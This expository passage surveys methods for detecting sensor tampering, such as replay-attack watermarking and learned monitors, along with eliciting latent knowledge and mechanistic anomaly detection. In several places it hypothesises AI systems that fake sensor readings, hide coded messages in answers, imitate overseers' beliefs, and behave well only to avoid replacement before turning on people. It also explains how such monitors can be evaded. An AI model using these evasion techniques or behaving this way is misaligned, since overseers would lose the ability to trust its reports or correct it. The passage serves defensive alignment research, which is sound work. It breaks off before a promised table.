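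Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a countermeasure, which *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, by Liu, Mo and Johansson, describes in detail. The controller adds a small, secret random signal to its commands. The live system responds to this signal, while a recording contains only responses to older ones. In the vault, an operator could switch a lamp on or off each minute according to a secret coin toss. Live footage would always match the tosses, but old footage would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten in a row.

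The response of an industrial plant is harder to see than a lamp, so detection there is statistical. The controller predicts the next readings and computes the squared prediction error, scaled so that it averages m for a system with m sensors. Let 𝒜 be the matrix that describes how a mismatch between the recording and the controller's prediction carries over from one step to the next. If 𝒜 is stable, mismatches die out, and without a secret signal the detection rate under replay falls to the false alarm rate. (If 𝒜 is unstable, the mismatch grows and the ordinary detector eventually catches the replay.)

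With a secret signal of covariance Q, the average error under replay rises to

m + 2 tr(Cᵀ P⁻¹ C U), where U = 𝒜U𝒜ᵀ + BQBᵀ.

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, P is the normal covariance of the prediction errors, and U measures how far the signal moves the predicted state. The factor of 2 arises because the recording contains the effects of an old signal and the prediction contains those of the new one. In a one-sensor system with B = C = P = 1, 𝒜 = 0.5 and Q = 0.3, the value of U is 0.3/(1 − 0.25) = 0.4, and the average error rises from 1 to 1.8.

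The signal also makes control worse, because the commands are no longer the best ones available. This loss and the rise in the error are both proportional to Q, so doubling the rise doubles the loss. Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, look for the best detection achievable with a given loss of performance. Sinopoli notes that an operator can also accept a longer delay before detection.

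Designing the best signal requires an accurate model of the plant. Liu, Mo and Johansson describe a method that learns the model while the plant runs, if nobody attacks during the learning phase. They tested it on a simulated system with three sensors and allowed the signal to worsen control performance by 10%. The detector's score rose clearly when the replay began.

They also describe a scheme that does not reduce control performance. Each sensor passes its readings through a filter whose settings change from time to time, and the receiver reverses the filter. A recording made under old settings generally decodes incorrectly. This protects the connection between the sensor and the controller, but it would not help against a thief who hangs a screen in front of the camera, because the camera would encode the false picture correctly.

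The thief at the tank can also defeat secret signals. If the operator secretly pumps in 3 litres, the false reading rises by 3 litres along with the true level, because the thief adds a correction to the live reading instead of replacing it. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that if undetectable attacks on a linear system exist without a secret signal, they also exist with one, and an attacker can design them without knowing the signal. Secret signals therefore catch replay and similar attacks that discard the live response, but a well-informed attacker can avoid discarding it.

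A defender can also disturb a system by changing its dynamics, which Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues discuss as a moving target approach. An attacker's correction has to fit the system's equations, so it may stop fitting if the equations change without the attacker's knowledge. *Zero Dynamics Attack Detection and Isolation in Cyber-Physical Systems with Event-triggered Communication* (2025) uses auxiliary systems to detect attacks that exploit the zero dynamics.

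### Learning how readings normally relate

These methods rely on existing equations. Without such equations, a monitor must learn from data how the readings normally relate to one another.

*Feature Shift Detection* (Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye, 2020) considers an attacker who takes over one sensor and replaces its readings with ones from an earlier day. The sensor's marginal distribution p(xⱼ), which describes its readings by themselves, stays the same, but its conditional distribution given the readings of all the other sensors, p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ), changes. For example, two vibration sensors on the same machine normally register a jolt together, but the compromised sensor registers jolts at the wrong times.

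Their test compares each sensor's conditional distribution in a trusted sample with that in a new sample. To avoid a separate calculation for every sensor, they fit one probability density p(x) to all the readings and take the gradient of log p(x). Since

∂ log p(x)/∂xⱼ = ∂ log p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ)/∂xⱼ,

each component of the gradient depends only on one sensor's conditional distribution, and a single calculation covers them all.

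Kulinski and colleagues simulated networks of 25 sensors and attacked one by shuffling its readings. They varied the mutual information between this sensor and the others, which measures how much can be inferred about its readings from theirs. (In natural units, two sensors whose readings follow a bell curve have mutual information of 0.2 if their correlation is about 0.57, and 0.01 if it is about 0.14.) At 0.2, the test caught 96% of attacks and identified the right sensor. This fell to 86% at 0.1, 55% at 0.05 and 13% at 0.01. An existing method that tests marginal distributions scored 0% at every level, because shuffling a sensor's readings doesn't change their marginal distribution.

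The results on real data were much weaker. The researchers used records of household energy use, gas sensors and COVID-19 deaths in ten US states. Normal readings drift over time in all three, and the basic test always raised an alarm, whether or not there was an attack. Two versions that allow for drift caught between 66% and 100% of attacks when the researchers shuffled the records in time. With the records in their real order, the better version caught 63% of attacks on the energy data, under 5% on the gas data and none on the COVID-19 data. Kulinski and colleagues also warn that an attacker who controls several correlated sensors can defeat the test by changing them together, as in the (5, 5) error.

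Some changes leave even the conditional distributions intact. Suppose two sensors record the horizontal and vertical positions, x and y, of a mark on a turning shaft. If the shaft reverses direction but keeps the same speed, the mark passes through the same points equally often, so every statistic that ignores the order of the readings stays the same. But the equations of motion change from ẋ = y, ẏ = −x to ẋ = −y, ẏ = x.

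In *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, Banerjee and Gupta (2026) study hidden changes, in which a system's dynamics change but the distribution of its data does not. They built eight benchmarks whose training data contain ordinary anomalies but no hidden changes, and whose test data contain both. According to Papernotes' machine-written summary of the paper, six benchmarks are simulations of drones, an aircraft and automated insulin delivery. The other two use real recordings of a blocked tube in a drug delivery system and of epileptic seizures.

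Existing detectors performed far worse on these benchmarks than their published scores on other data suggest. Banerjee and Gupta attribute many of those scores to two lenient evaluation practices. One is to count every point in an anomalous period as detected if the detector flags any of them. The other is to choose the alarm threshold using the test data and their labels. When both practices were used, even an untrained rule could match or beat the trained detectors.

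Their own method, SPIE-AD, watches the equations of motion:

1. It divides normal data into time windows and fits a differential equation with few terms to each.
2. It scores a new window by comparing its coefficients with those from the normal windows.
3. It uses separate normal data to find the range in which normal scores should fall, and raises an alarm outside that range.

No step requires an example of an anomaly. Banerjee and Gupta report that SPIE-AD beat the existing detectors on all eight benchmarks. The Papernotes summary lists F1 scores for six of the benchmarks, calculated without credit for whole periods. An F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies caught, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

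| Benchmark | SPIE-AD | Best existing detector | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (F8Stuck) | 92.0 | 80.3 | 11.7 |
| Drone (UAVSimG) | 94.2 | 64.3 | 29.9 |
| Drone (UAVEMA) | 96.5 | 36.0 | 60.5 |
| Insulin delivery (AIDCartridge) | 91.5 | 13.8 | 77.7 |
| Drug delivery, real data | 70.0 | 57.9 | 12.1 |
| Epilepsy, real data | 69.0 | 33.1 | 35.9 |

The advantage varies widely, and SPIE-AD's score drops to about 70 on real recordings, which are noisier. The method also needs a system whose behaviour can be described by a short equation.

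The monitor may have a blind direction of its own. In the Papernotes summary, the score in step 2 is the average inner product between the new coefficients and the normal ones. For the shaft, the normal coefficients are (1, −1), which give a score of 1·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 2. When the shaft turns backwards, the coefficients are (−1, 1) and the score is −2, which sets off the alarm. But the coefficients (2, 0), which describe quite different motion, also score 2, so this change, like an error of the form Hc, does not affect the number that the monitor checks.

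Both learning methods rely on relations between readings, across sensors for Kulinski and colleagues and across time for Banerjee and Gupta. They can therefore help in case (ii), but not if the tampered readings preserve all these relations.

### Withholding sensors from the planner

An AI that searches for plans poses a further difficulty, because any sensor that people use to score its plans becomes something worth faking. In *some hacky elk ideas*, John Wentworth proposes leaving some sensors out of the score. The predictor learns to forecast every sensor. The planner then chooses the actions A that maximise

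E[u(later visible readings) | do(A), earlier visible readings],

where u is the score and the visible readings exclude the withheld ones. A plan that fakes only the visible camera scores as well as a plan that fakes everything. If faking the withheld sensors would use up any resources that could improve the visible fake, the planner leaves them alone. People compare the forecasts before anyone carries out the plan. If the visible camera will show a diamond and the withheld one an empty pedestal, the plan involves tampering.

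This works even if the planner has information about where the withheld sensors are, because fooling them does not advance its goal. It can still fool them by accident. One reader of the post pointed out that a screen placed far from two ceiling cameras blocks the view of both. Another added that the problem gets worse as the number of visible cameras grows. With many visible cameras, the easiest plan may be to use a counterfeit diamond, which fools the withheld cameras too. It is safer to withhold a whole type of measurement, such as weight, because faking the images does not also fake that measurement.

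The argument about incentives does not apply to an outside thief, who wants to fool everyone. Wentworth suggests using earlier readings as the withheld data. If the diamond has a tiny flaw that the thief does not know about, the fake picture will lack it, and comparing the picture with older footage will show the difference. This fails if the thief put up the screen before the first recording or can study the real diamond. A thief with access to the predictor can do more damage by looking up its forecast and then doing something else.

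Readers also objected that the check works only once. Wentworth agreed with one of them that the check can reveal that a design has failed but is not a way to build one that succeeds. If the designers adjust the system until the discrepancy disappears, they may end up with a planner that fakes every sensor.

Another reader thought "once" too strict and distinguished designs that the withheld sensors catch, designs that fool them and honest designs. Suppose tampering is initially equally likely to be hard or easy to avoid. If it is hard to avoid, the sensors catch 90% of designs, 8% fool them and 2% are honest. If it is easy to avoid, the shares are 20%, 2% and 78%. A design that passes on the first attempt then has an 89% chance of being honest. The chance is 70% for a design that passes after one earlier design failed, 42% after two failures and 26% after three, because each failure makes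 it more likely that tampering is hard to avoid.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, as if the designers started over with a different approach each time. If they keep training the same system against the check, the figures should fall faster. The reader who raised the objection accepted that a few repeats could still be informative, but wanted safety teams to treat the check as a last line of defence that should never be triggered.

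### Making tampering harder than the task

A planner has no reason to fake sensor readings if doing the job is easier. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers hardening sensors until faking the readings is harder. People would install many redundant sensors, study how each could fail, and have teams try to defeat them. ARC observes that it is hard to imagine a human rebellion today succeeding without leaving a trace.

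The requirement compares the difficulty of faking the footage with the difficulty of the task, so it gets stricter as the task gets harder. Sensors that are good enough when the task is to keep out a burglar may be too weak when the task is to stop a sophisticated robber, because faking the footage may then be easier than stopping the robber.

ARC gives several reasons for optimism. AI systems can help to design sensors and find their weaknesses, so people need not match an AI unaided. The sensors only have to help people judge whether a particular record *could* be the result of tampering, not establish for certain whether a rebellion is under way, and people can reject anything that looks avoidably odd. Many of the most worrying plans also involve building another agent to do the tampering, and people can watch for that kind of delegation.

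ARC also has two main worries. The first is that the "sensor reading" the predictor has learned to forecast may in practice be whatever number ends up in a file in a data centre. An AI that seized control of the data centre could then write any number it liked, however good the camera was. The second is that the most capable AI systems might all tamper if they could, with only physical defences stopping them. One mistaken assumption or outside shock could make those defences fail. Hardening the sensors step by step might even make the eventual failure worse, because systems could work well for a long time before one of them found a way to defeat all the sensors at once.

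A more modest aim would be to make sensors robust enough that a planner could tamper with them only on purpose. People would still need a way to recognise when a planner is trying to tamper, and ARC sees this as the main obstacle.

### Changes that no sensor would reveal

Installing every useful sensor may be impractical, but a model could predict what a missing sensor would show. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* examines this idea. People install randomly chosen sensors and train a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description. They then use the model to predict the readings of sensors they never built.

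But every training example describes a sensor that exists. If a model accurately represents its situation, its predictions may reflect that nobody built the sensor in question. The most natural prediction might then be whatever would appear in the data if somebody entered a description of a nonexistent sensor, which need not have anything to do with the vault. And if an AI in the vault finds every sensor and falsifies its readings, a correct prediction of what this sensor would have shown may be a false reading.

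ARC then describes a case in which no possible sensor would help. An AI has secretly built tiny machines that take apart the objects in the room and replace them with copies that look the same from outside. If someone cracks an egg, the machines play the sound of the shell breaking and produce a yolk. Machines that were good enough could imitate the result of almost any test, so this example comes close to case (i) for every sensor people could install.

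People could also run experiments afterwards. If they suspect the room is empty, another AI might guide them through building an X-ray machine to check. But the tampering may extend to the equipment that runs the experiment or the instruments that record the result. It seems safer to use the sensors that the AI itself relies on, since ruining those would hurt the AI too. ARC replies that the AI could hide the information it needs in the finest details of a video that looks harmless to people, or switch to other sensors of its own.

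An experiment that an AI proposes could also do the tampering itself and so produce alarming evidence in a normal room. Counting the steps needed to produce that evidence does not reliably distinguish this case from earlier tampering. The count would work if exposing earlier tampering always took fewer steps than tampering from scratch, but in ARC's counterexample, tampering that takes N steps to undo takes 10N + 100 steps to carry out. If an AI spends 200 steps on tampering, 10 steps expose it. If it spends 2,100, exposure takes 200 steps, whereas tampering with an untouched room takes little more than 100, so by this measure the heavily tampered room looks safer than the untouched one.

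Another proposal is to interrupt plans halfway, or to compare them with similar plans that tamper visibly. For example, a thief who has to specify a fake picture could specify an absurd one with almost the same steps. ARC's counterexample is an AI that first commits itself to its next 50,000 actions, using a device that cuts its power if it departs from them. Any small change to the plan then prevents the tampering, so there is no similar plan that tampers visibly to compare it with.

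ARC claims only that these failures are possible and doesn't estimate how likely they are. That possibility is enough to rule out a worst-case guarantee, but it is little help in deciding whether a scale under the diamond is worth installing. ARC also notes that the example works only if people see nothing suspicious in the actions that build the tiny machines. A predictor that is given those actions and can forecast how the false egg will crack may have had to infer that the machines are there.

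## Getting the model to report what it knows

Even if a predictor has inferred that tiny machines are faking the egg, people still need a way to get that conclusion out of it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report such conclusions when asked. It is meant for case (iii), where the predictor's inputs contain the evidence but people cannot interpret it. Christiano and colleagues want answers only to plain questions with unambiguous answers, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, so the model does not have to explain the robber's technique. If the answer is "no", people can reject the plan, however good the forecast footage looks.

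### Two reporters that pass the same test

Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor whose first stage predicts what will happen in the vault and whose second stage turns that prediction into footage. They attach a reporter to the first stage, where it can use the prediction before the second stage reduces it to footage.

People train the reporter on nights they understand, penalizing it for each wrong answer. For example, they might let a weak AI run the vault, one that sometimes tampers with the camera but so clumsily that anyone watching would notice. They hope that a reporter that learns to answer correctly on these nights will still do so when a stronger AI runs the vault and nobody can check.

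Two different reporters would get a perfect score in this training. Suppose the predictor records what is at each point in space, whereas people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad. One reporter, the direct translator, searches the predictor's record for the diamond and converts its position into one of these descriptions. The other, the human simulator, uses only the plan and the footage to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

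They differ only where the footage misleads people. The last two rows below show the Alignment Research Center's example of this, a pair of worlds that produce identical footage.

| What happens | Footage | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy theft | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| No theft | Diamond in place | Yes | Yes |
| Theft with a hacked camera | Diamond in place | No | Yes |

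The training data cannot contain the last row with the right label, because nobody who watched the footage would know to write "no". If the data includes such a night, people label it "yes", and training penalises the direct translator for answering correctly. Even one undetected theft in a million nights costs the direct translator its perfect score, while the human simulator keeps its own.

Christiano and colleagues think careful labelling can make such errors rare enough. They suggest penalising only answers that people confidently reject, and having another AI point out how a label might be wrong. A reporter that can learn from 10,000 examples also tolerates more errors than one that needs a billion. They worry most that training may produce the human simulator even if every label is right.

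Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a version of this. They call an answer y to a question about a hidden variable Y honest if

Pr(Y = y | what the model observes)

is at least as high as for any other answer, where Pr is the model's own estimate. During training, an evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess, which depends on what the *evaluator* observes. If the evaluator makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, every model that earns the highest possible reward copies those mistakes. If the evaluator makes none in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a model that gives the evaluator's answer instead of its own.

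The second result holds because both models behave optimally in training, so a method that does not distinguish between optimal models cannot exclude either. The result does not show how likely the bad outcome is, and it does not rule out methods that select between the models by examining their internals, as most ELK proposals do.

### Better labels

Before turning to the model's internals, people can try collecting labels for nights that would fool an observer. Whoever plans the tampering knows what happened even if nobody watching can tell. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with a hundred software weaknesses that people could find if they looked. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9. The observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, checks them and finds nothing wrong. If the operator labels that night, a reporter that imitates the observer will get it wrong.

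But a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses, answers correctly. This reporter fails only when an attack depends on something that people do not know at all, and no human operator can plan such an attack. The extra labels therefore reduce the range of attacks that the reporter misses, but they do not eliminate it.

AI assistants could teach people more, which could let the operators plan subtler attacks. Christiano and colleagues object that training a predictor may be a more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than any process that people can follow. For instance, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain why. With limited resources, the predictor may then always have knowledge that the best-informed observer lacks.

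A related idea is to train on judgments of increasing quality and extrapolate. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a language model how good the oversight behind each training example is, then asking it, once deployed, for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. The Alignment Research Center considered a similar scheme in 2022, in which a number n attached to each judgment showed how careful it was. It worried that the model would learn what process produces the labels at each n. If n never went above 5 in training, the most likely explanation for an example marked 100 might be a typing error, and the model would answer as if it were one.

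### Preferring one reporter to the other

If both reporters make no mistakes in training, a penalty on something other than mistakes can decide between them. Training then minimises

errors + λ · penalty,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. An obvious candidate is complexity. The direct translator works like a dictionary, whereas the human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, so a preference for simple reporters might select the translator.

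Christiano and colleagues test this on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. Their predictor tracks individual cells. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects that move, flicker or stay still. To say whether an object is present, the direct translator must store the object's pattern of cells, which takes space proportional to the object's size. The rules people use to follow the object grow more slowly with its size, so for large enough objects, imitating people is simpler than translating directly.

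In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered the public $5,000 to $50,000 for a training method that would survive every counterexample described so far. The center reported receiving 197 proposals and awarding 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, $274,000 in all. Defeating a prizewinning proposal required a new assumption about the world, but none of these proposals solved the problem in the worst case.

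### Rewarding answers that vary

The human simulator gives the same answer for both worlds with identical footage, while the direct translator gives different answers if the predictor distinguishes the two worlds. Some contestants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, or whose answers are hard to predict.

The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter can use the internal state as a random seed, the number that starts a random number generator, to pick one of the worlds that a person would consider possible after seeing the footage. The reporter then describes that world.

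To detect a change that the footage hides, the reporter's answers must depend on the predictor's internal state, but that is far from enough. Suppose a person who sees a quiet night thinks there is a 1% chance of a hidden theft. The reporter then answers "gone" on 1% of quiet nights, chosen by a few stray digits in the predictor's activations. Its answers vary with the internal state, as the reward requires. But if those digits have nothing to do with theft, it answers "gone" on 1% of nights with a hidden theft and 1% of nights without one, which is no better than chance.

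### Rewarding answers that help another AI

Random answers are of little use, so the next idea was to reward the reporter for useful ones. In the most common version, a second AI reads the reporter's answers and tries to guess the predictor's activations, and the reporter gets a higher reward when the guesses are better. If the second AI has limited computing power, a true description of the vault should help it, but it may be unable to infer the activations from randomly chosen answers.

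In the simplest counterexample, the reporter uses its choice of wording as a code. "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "The pedestal has the diamond on it" mean the same to a person, but one can stand for 0 and the other for 1. Allowing only "yes" and "no" prevents this, but the reporter can still encode information in its answers to questions people can't check, because no answer to those questions is penalized.

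Such a code can even carry more information than honest answers. If the true answer to a question is "yes" 99% of the time, an honest answer carries about 0.08 bits of information on average. A "yes" or "no" used as a code symbol can carry a full bit. The second AI may therefore do better with coded answers than with honest ones.

Several contestants tried to stop the reporter from hiding coded messages in its answers by requiring all the answers to be consistent. The Alignment Research Center responded that the reporter could hide its message in the choice of a consistent story. For example, what is happening on the dark side of the moon has almost no bearing on the other answers, so the reporter can describe it in whatever way suits the code. People can avoid asking irrelevant questions like this, but if tampering is possible, the footage also leaves many relevant facts open, including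 whether tampering occurred. The reporter might then use the answer people need to encode part of its message.

Choosing a consistent story that contains a message may be too hard to compute. The Alignment Research Center treated this as a real extra assumption and gave prizes to proposals that required it. If the assumption holds, a second AI could learn about the theft from answers that reveal nothing about it to people. Rewarding a model for information about the hidden state does not ensure that its words keep their ordinary meaning.

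### Requiring similar answers in similar worlds

Sam Marks proposed comparing answers across a series of attempts in which the robber raises a screen in 1 second, then 0.5, then 0.25 and so on. The camera records the ninth attempt but misses the tenth. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about both, because nearly the same thing happens. The human simulator reports a theft on each of the first nine attempts, then reports that all is well on the tenth.

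A penalty could discourage such jumps. The training process would search for pairs of situations in which the predictor's activations are close together, and penalise a reporter whose answers about them are far apart. People can be sure about the ninth attempt because the tampering is visible, and the penalty would use that case to catch tampering they can't see.

The difficulty is that two situations can be close in the world but far apart in the activations, or the reverse. The Alignment Research Center describes a predictor that stores its conclusions as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the text, but it can change the meaning from a safe diamond to a stolen one. The direct translator then has to reverse its answer and incurs the penalty, while the human simulator can keep the same answer if the footage stays the same.

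Training the predictor to use a smoother representation may not help, because the world itself contains jumps. For example, a ball may roll over a ridge while a slightly slower one rolls back, so a small difference in momentum becomes a large difference in position a few seconds later. The Alignment Research Center found no definition of continuity that reliably favours the direct translator.

The same problem affects any detector that measures how far a new situation is from familiar ones. Yu and colleagues' robots accepted dangerous commands because their model's predictions hardly changed when the steering did. In this case, the model may represent the danger well, but the distance between its activations can still be a poor measure of how much the world has changed.

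### Penalising dependence on many activations

The human simulator needs the forecast footage, which the predictor computes last, while the direct translator needs the facts about the vault that the predictor uses to derive the footage. This suggests penalizing the reporter for every activation it reads, or for all the computation needed to reach those activations.

Suppose a robber puts up a fake picture and leaves with the diamond, and the picture later rips. The direct translator can answer "gone" once the predictor has computed that the diamond was stolen. The human simulator can answer only after the predictor has also computed that the picture will rip, because what people will believe depends on that. The penalty therefore favours the direct translator.

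Christiano and colleagues reverse the order of events. A very competent robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has computed the tampering, people's belief that the diamond is safe is settled, but whether the robber will take it is not. A reporter that stops reading as soon as either the truth or people's belief is settled can therefore save computation by answering "yes". The penalty thus rewards a reporter that detects careless thefts but misses careful ones.

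Some contestants wanted to specify in advance which activations the reporter may read for each question. This assumes that the predictor always stores the relevant fact in the same place. The Alignment Research Center points out that a predictor might store a list of claims about the world, where each claim's position depends on what the predictor detected first. A reporter that may read only fixed positions would then miss most facts.

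Others suggested giving many reporters different random selections of activations, in the hope that some selections would allow translation but not imitation. This fails if imitation needs far fewer activations. Suppose translation needs 1,000 particular activations and imitation needs 10 others. Each activation must have about a 99.3% chance of being included for one selection in a thousand to contain all 1,000. At that rate, 93% of selections also contain the 10 that imitation needs, so nearly every reporter that could translate could also imitate.

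### Comparing answers across many nights

Patterns across many answers may also reveal a human simulator, even when no single answer does. Christiano and colleagues describe a set of situations in which a robber takes the diamond unless the vault prevents it. The vault prevents the theft 1% of the time and tampers with the camera 1% of the time, so the diamond looks safe in about 2% of cases.

In some cases, the vault repeatedly accesses a particular part of its memory. The predictor has learned that this corrupts the camera, and it assigns a 49% probability to tampering in these cases. People can see the memory access but don't know what it does, so they still put the probability at 1%. The diamond will look safe in about half of these cases, and each time a person would see two equally good explanations, that the vault prevented the theft or that it tampered with the camera.

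The human simulator therefore reports tampering in about 25% of these cases and a safe diamond in another 25%, but almost never both. If the two were independent, as people believe they are before they see the footage, they would occur together about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time, a safe diamond 1% of the time, and both 0.5% of the time, as expected if they were independent. Reasoning backwards from the footage makes the human simulator's two answers negatively correlated, and training can penalise that correlation.

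A dishonest reporter could adjust its answers to remove the correlation, but it would first have to determine in which direction people are wrong about the memory access. This might require running the whole predictor on many other cases, and honest translation could then take less computation. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a reporter could find people's errors with less computation by using a model of intermediate size. They call their argument far from watertight and think that a consistency check giving honesty a large advantage may well exist.

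### Whether real models are like the counterexamples

A counterexample in this contest only had to be possible. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". In the rules, it asked for a method that works when all the difficulties occur together: the predictor's model of the world is vastly larger than people's, translation between the two is extremely complex, and imitating people is easy.

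Much of the case against the fixes depends on that last contrast. Training favors the random seed, the code and the extrapolated judgments only if imitating people is simpler or faster than translating. If a real model keeps "the diamond is in the room" in a form a small probe can read, translating takes less work, and even a plain preference for simplicity could select it. Optimists expect something like this. Christiano and colleagues describe one group who think ordinary training on questions with known answers will turn out to produce honest answers to hard ones. Another group expects trouble only from superintelligent systems and hopes weaker AIs will have helped solve the problem by then.

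They study the worst case anyway because a method that works on today's models may fail soon after AI systems surpass people, with little warning and little time to find another. They also consider it plausible that some of the computation in current networks has no short explanation. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a solution for the worst case exists at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. Friedl and colleagues still offered no solution in 2026, and their proof leaves out one of the main difficulties by assuming that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables.

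In practice, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a report of tampering from any of them as an alarm. A reporter that does well in training and then fails will probably fail by saying what people would believe, so an alarming report deserves attention even if only one reporter makes it. The method needs only one of them to be a direct translator. This reasoning fails if training rewards any reporter for raising alarms or for being different. False alarms also add up. If 50 reporters each independently raise one on 1% of normal nights, at least one will do so on about 39% of those nights.

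Neural networks may also be structured in a way that makes their knowledge easier to find than the worst case suggests. A companion post to *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) argues for methods that use no human labels, since these might recover beliefs that no person could have supplied. The method it discusses searches a model's activations for a feature that, like truth, takes opposite values on a statement and its negation. But "a person would believe this" behaves in much the same way, and *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that arbitrary features can also pass the consistency test.

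Experiments can show how often actual models resemble the worst case. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested label-free methods and training on easy questions under three realistic difficulties, and no technique did reliably well on all three. The more direct test for sensor tampering is to train a model on cases where the readings can be false, then check whether a probe trained only on trusted cases detects the false readings.

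## Flagging outputs produced for unusual reasons

A reporter has to put the predictor's conclusions into words that people understand, but training may instead produce a reporter that repeats what people already believe. In late 2022, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), which skips this translation and checks only whether a model produced an output in the usual way. In the vault example, people would find the reason the diamond usually appears safe in the predictor's forecasts. If the diamond also appears safe in the forecast for a new plan, they would check whether the usual reason still explains it, which doesn't require a list of the ways to fake a picture.

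### Why a theft breaks the usual explanation

In the trusted set, where the diamond appears safe because it is safe, the forecasts share a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels take the particular values needed to show a diamond, the views from different cameras are consistent, and the diamond keeps its shape and position from frame to frame.

One explanation for why the predictor forecasts this pattern is that developers trained it to match reality, and real diamonds look like that. ARC wants an explanation that derives the pattern from the network's weights and inputs, without mentioning the training. That explanation will differ between predictors. A simple predictor might represent the diamond as a basic object that stays where it is. A more detailed one might simulate light reflecting off atoms, so that the diamond persists in the forecast because its atoms keep a stable arrangement.

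If the predictor simulates light, swapping the diamond for a fake breaks this explanation, since the picture now matches only because the robber designed the fake that way. Feeding the camera a false picture also breaks it, because light from the pedestal no longer determines what the camera records. Even an atom-for-atom copy breaks it. The atoms normally stay in this arrangement because small disturbances are too weak to change it, but here an enormous disturbance happened to restore it exactly.

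ARC suspects that no robber can take the diamond and still have it appear on camera for the normal reason. If an action left the normal reason intact, it might not count as theft. ARC draws this intuition from examples, and it does not apply to a crude predictor that forecasts a diamond whatever the plan.

Christiano also states the problem in general terms. Let f(x) be a number computed from the model's output on an input x, such as 1 if the forecast shows a safe diamond and 0 if it does not. On the trusted set, f varies around its mean E[f]. For a new input x\*, the detector has to determine how much of the difference

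f(x\*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that make f vary on the trusted set.

For example, let f be the forecast brightness of the diamond, and suppose the predictor computes it as

f = 50 + 2L + T,

where L is how far someone has turned the lamp above its usual setting, and T is the effect of a false picture. In the trusted set, L averages zero and T is always zero, so the mean is 50. Now take two new plans that both lead to a forecast of 60. If L = 5 and T = 0, the lamp accounts for all 10 units of the difference. If L = 0 and T = 10, it accounts for none of them, and the detector should flag the forecast, although a brightness of 60 is perfectly ordinary.

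### Unusual inputs and unusual processing

In a 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Xu compares ordinary anomaly detection to a factory that measures its products and discards any that are far from average. Such measurements miss the harm if an AI has tampered with every instrument that could reveal it. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) instead checks whether the model produced its output in the usual way. For example, a model that has learned to add may use the same procedure on numbers larger than any in its training data, in which case the detector should not flag the output, even though the inputs are unusual.

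Xu and Filan also discuss the reverse case. An AI checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50 and attacks people from then on. Its developers train it up to day 40 and use it until day 60. An input from day 50 looks much like one from day 49, but any full explanation of the good behaviour in training has to include that the date check always gave the same result, and on day 50 the result changes. The detector can flag this change without any information about what the AI will do next.

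ARC suggests a small test of the same idea in the Game of Life, using a grid with sensors at (25, 25) and (75, 75). In the trusted examples, whenever the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a glider (a small pattern that moves diagonally across the grid) has travelled from the first to the second. Two separate gliders with the right timing would produce the same readings. A model that predicts these readings by following gliders has to follow two instead of one, and a detector should find this difference.

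Christiano hopes that MAD could also expose an AI that behaves well only as a strategy. He imagines a video predictor whose real aim is to maximise paperclips. It predicts accurately during training because it would otherwise be replaced, but later gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion. Both behaviours may use the same parts of the network. But during training, the predictions vary because the AI's beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to be accurate stays fixed. The later false predictions come from a change in that decision.

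Whether a scheming AI has a new reason when it turns on people depends on how finely the detector divides reasons. ARC's Jacob Hilton, in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (2025), recommended a series of critical posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher. Matolcsi objects that such an AI turns on people for the same reason it used to help them, which is to serve its long-term aims. "It pursues its goals" is therefore too coarse to be a useful explanation. The explanation has to include the belief that changed, such as the AI's estimate of whether an attack would now succeed.

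### A rule for when nobody knows which reasons are bad

A complete explanation of why the diamond appears safe may contain many mechanisms, and people may be unable to tell which of them are tampering. The explanation may include tampering even if the trusted set contains no actual tampering, because the predictor assigned it a small probability. ARC's proposed rule requires only an upper limit ε on the share of the effect that comes from tampering and other bad mechanisms in the trusted set.

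In the simplest version, only one reason operates at a time, and reason k accounts for a share pₖ of the cases in which the diamond appears safe. ARC calls a set S of reasons plausibly good if

Σ pₖ over the reasons in S ≥ (1 − ε) · Σ pₖ over all reasons.

For a new case, the detector finds the plausibly good set that explains the least of the diamond's safe appearance. It flags the case if that set explains none of it.

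Suppose four reasons account for all the cases. The table shows what happens to a new case produced by each reason, at three values of ε.

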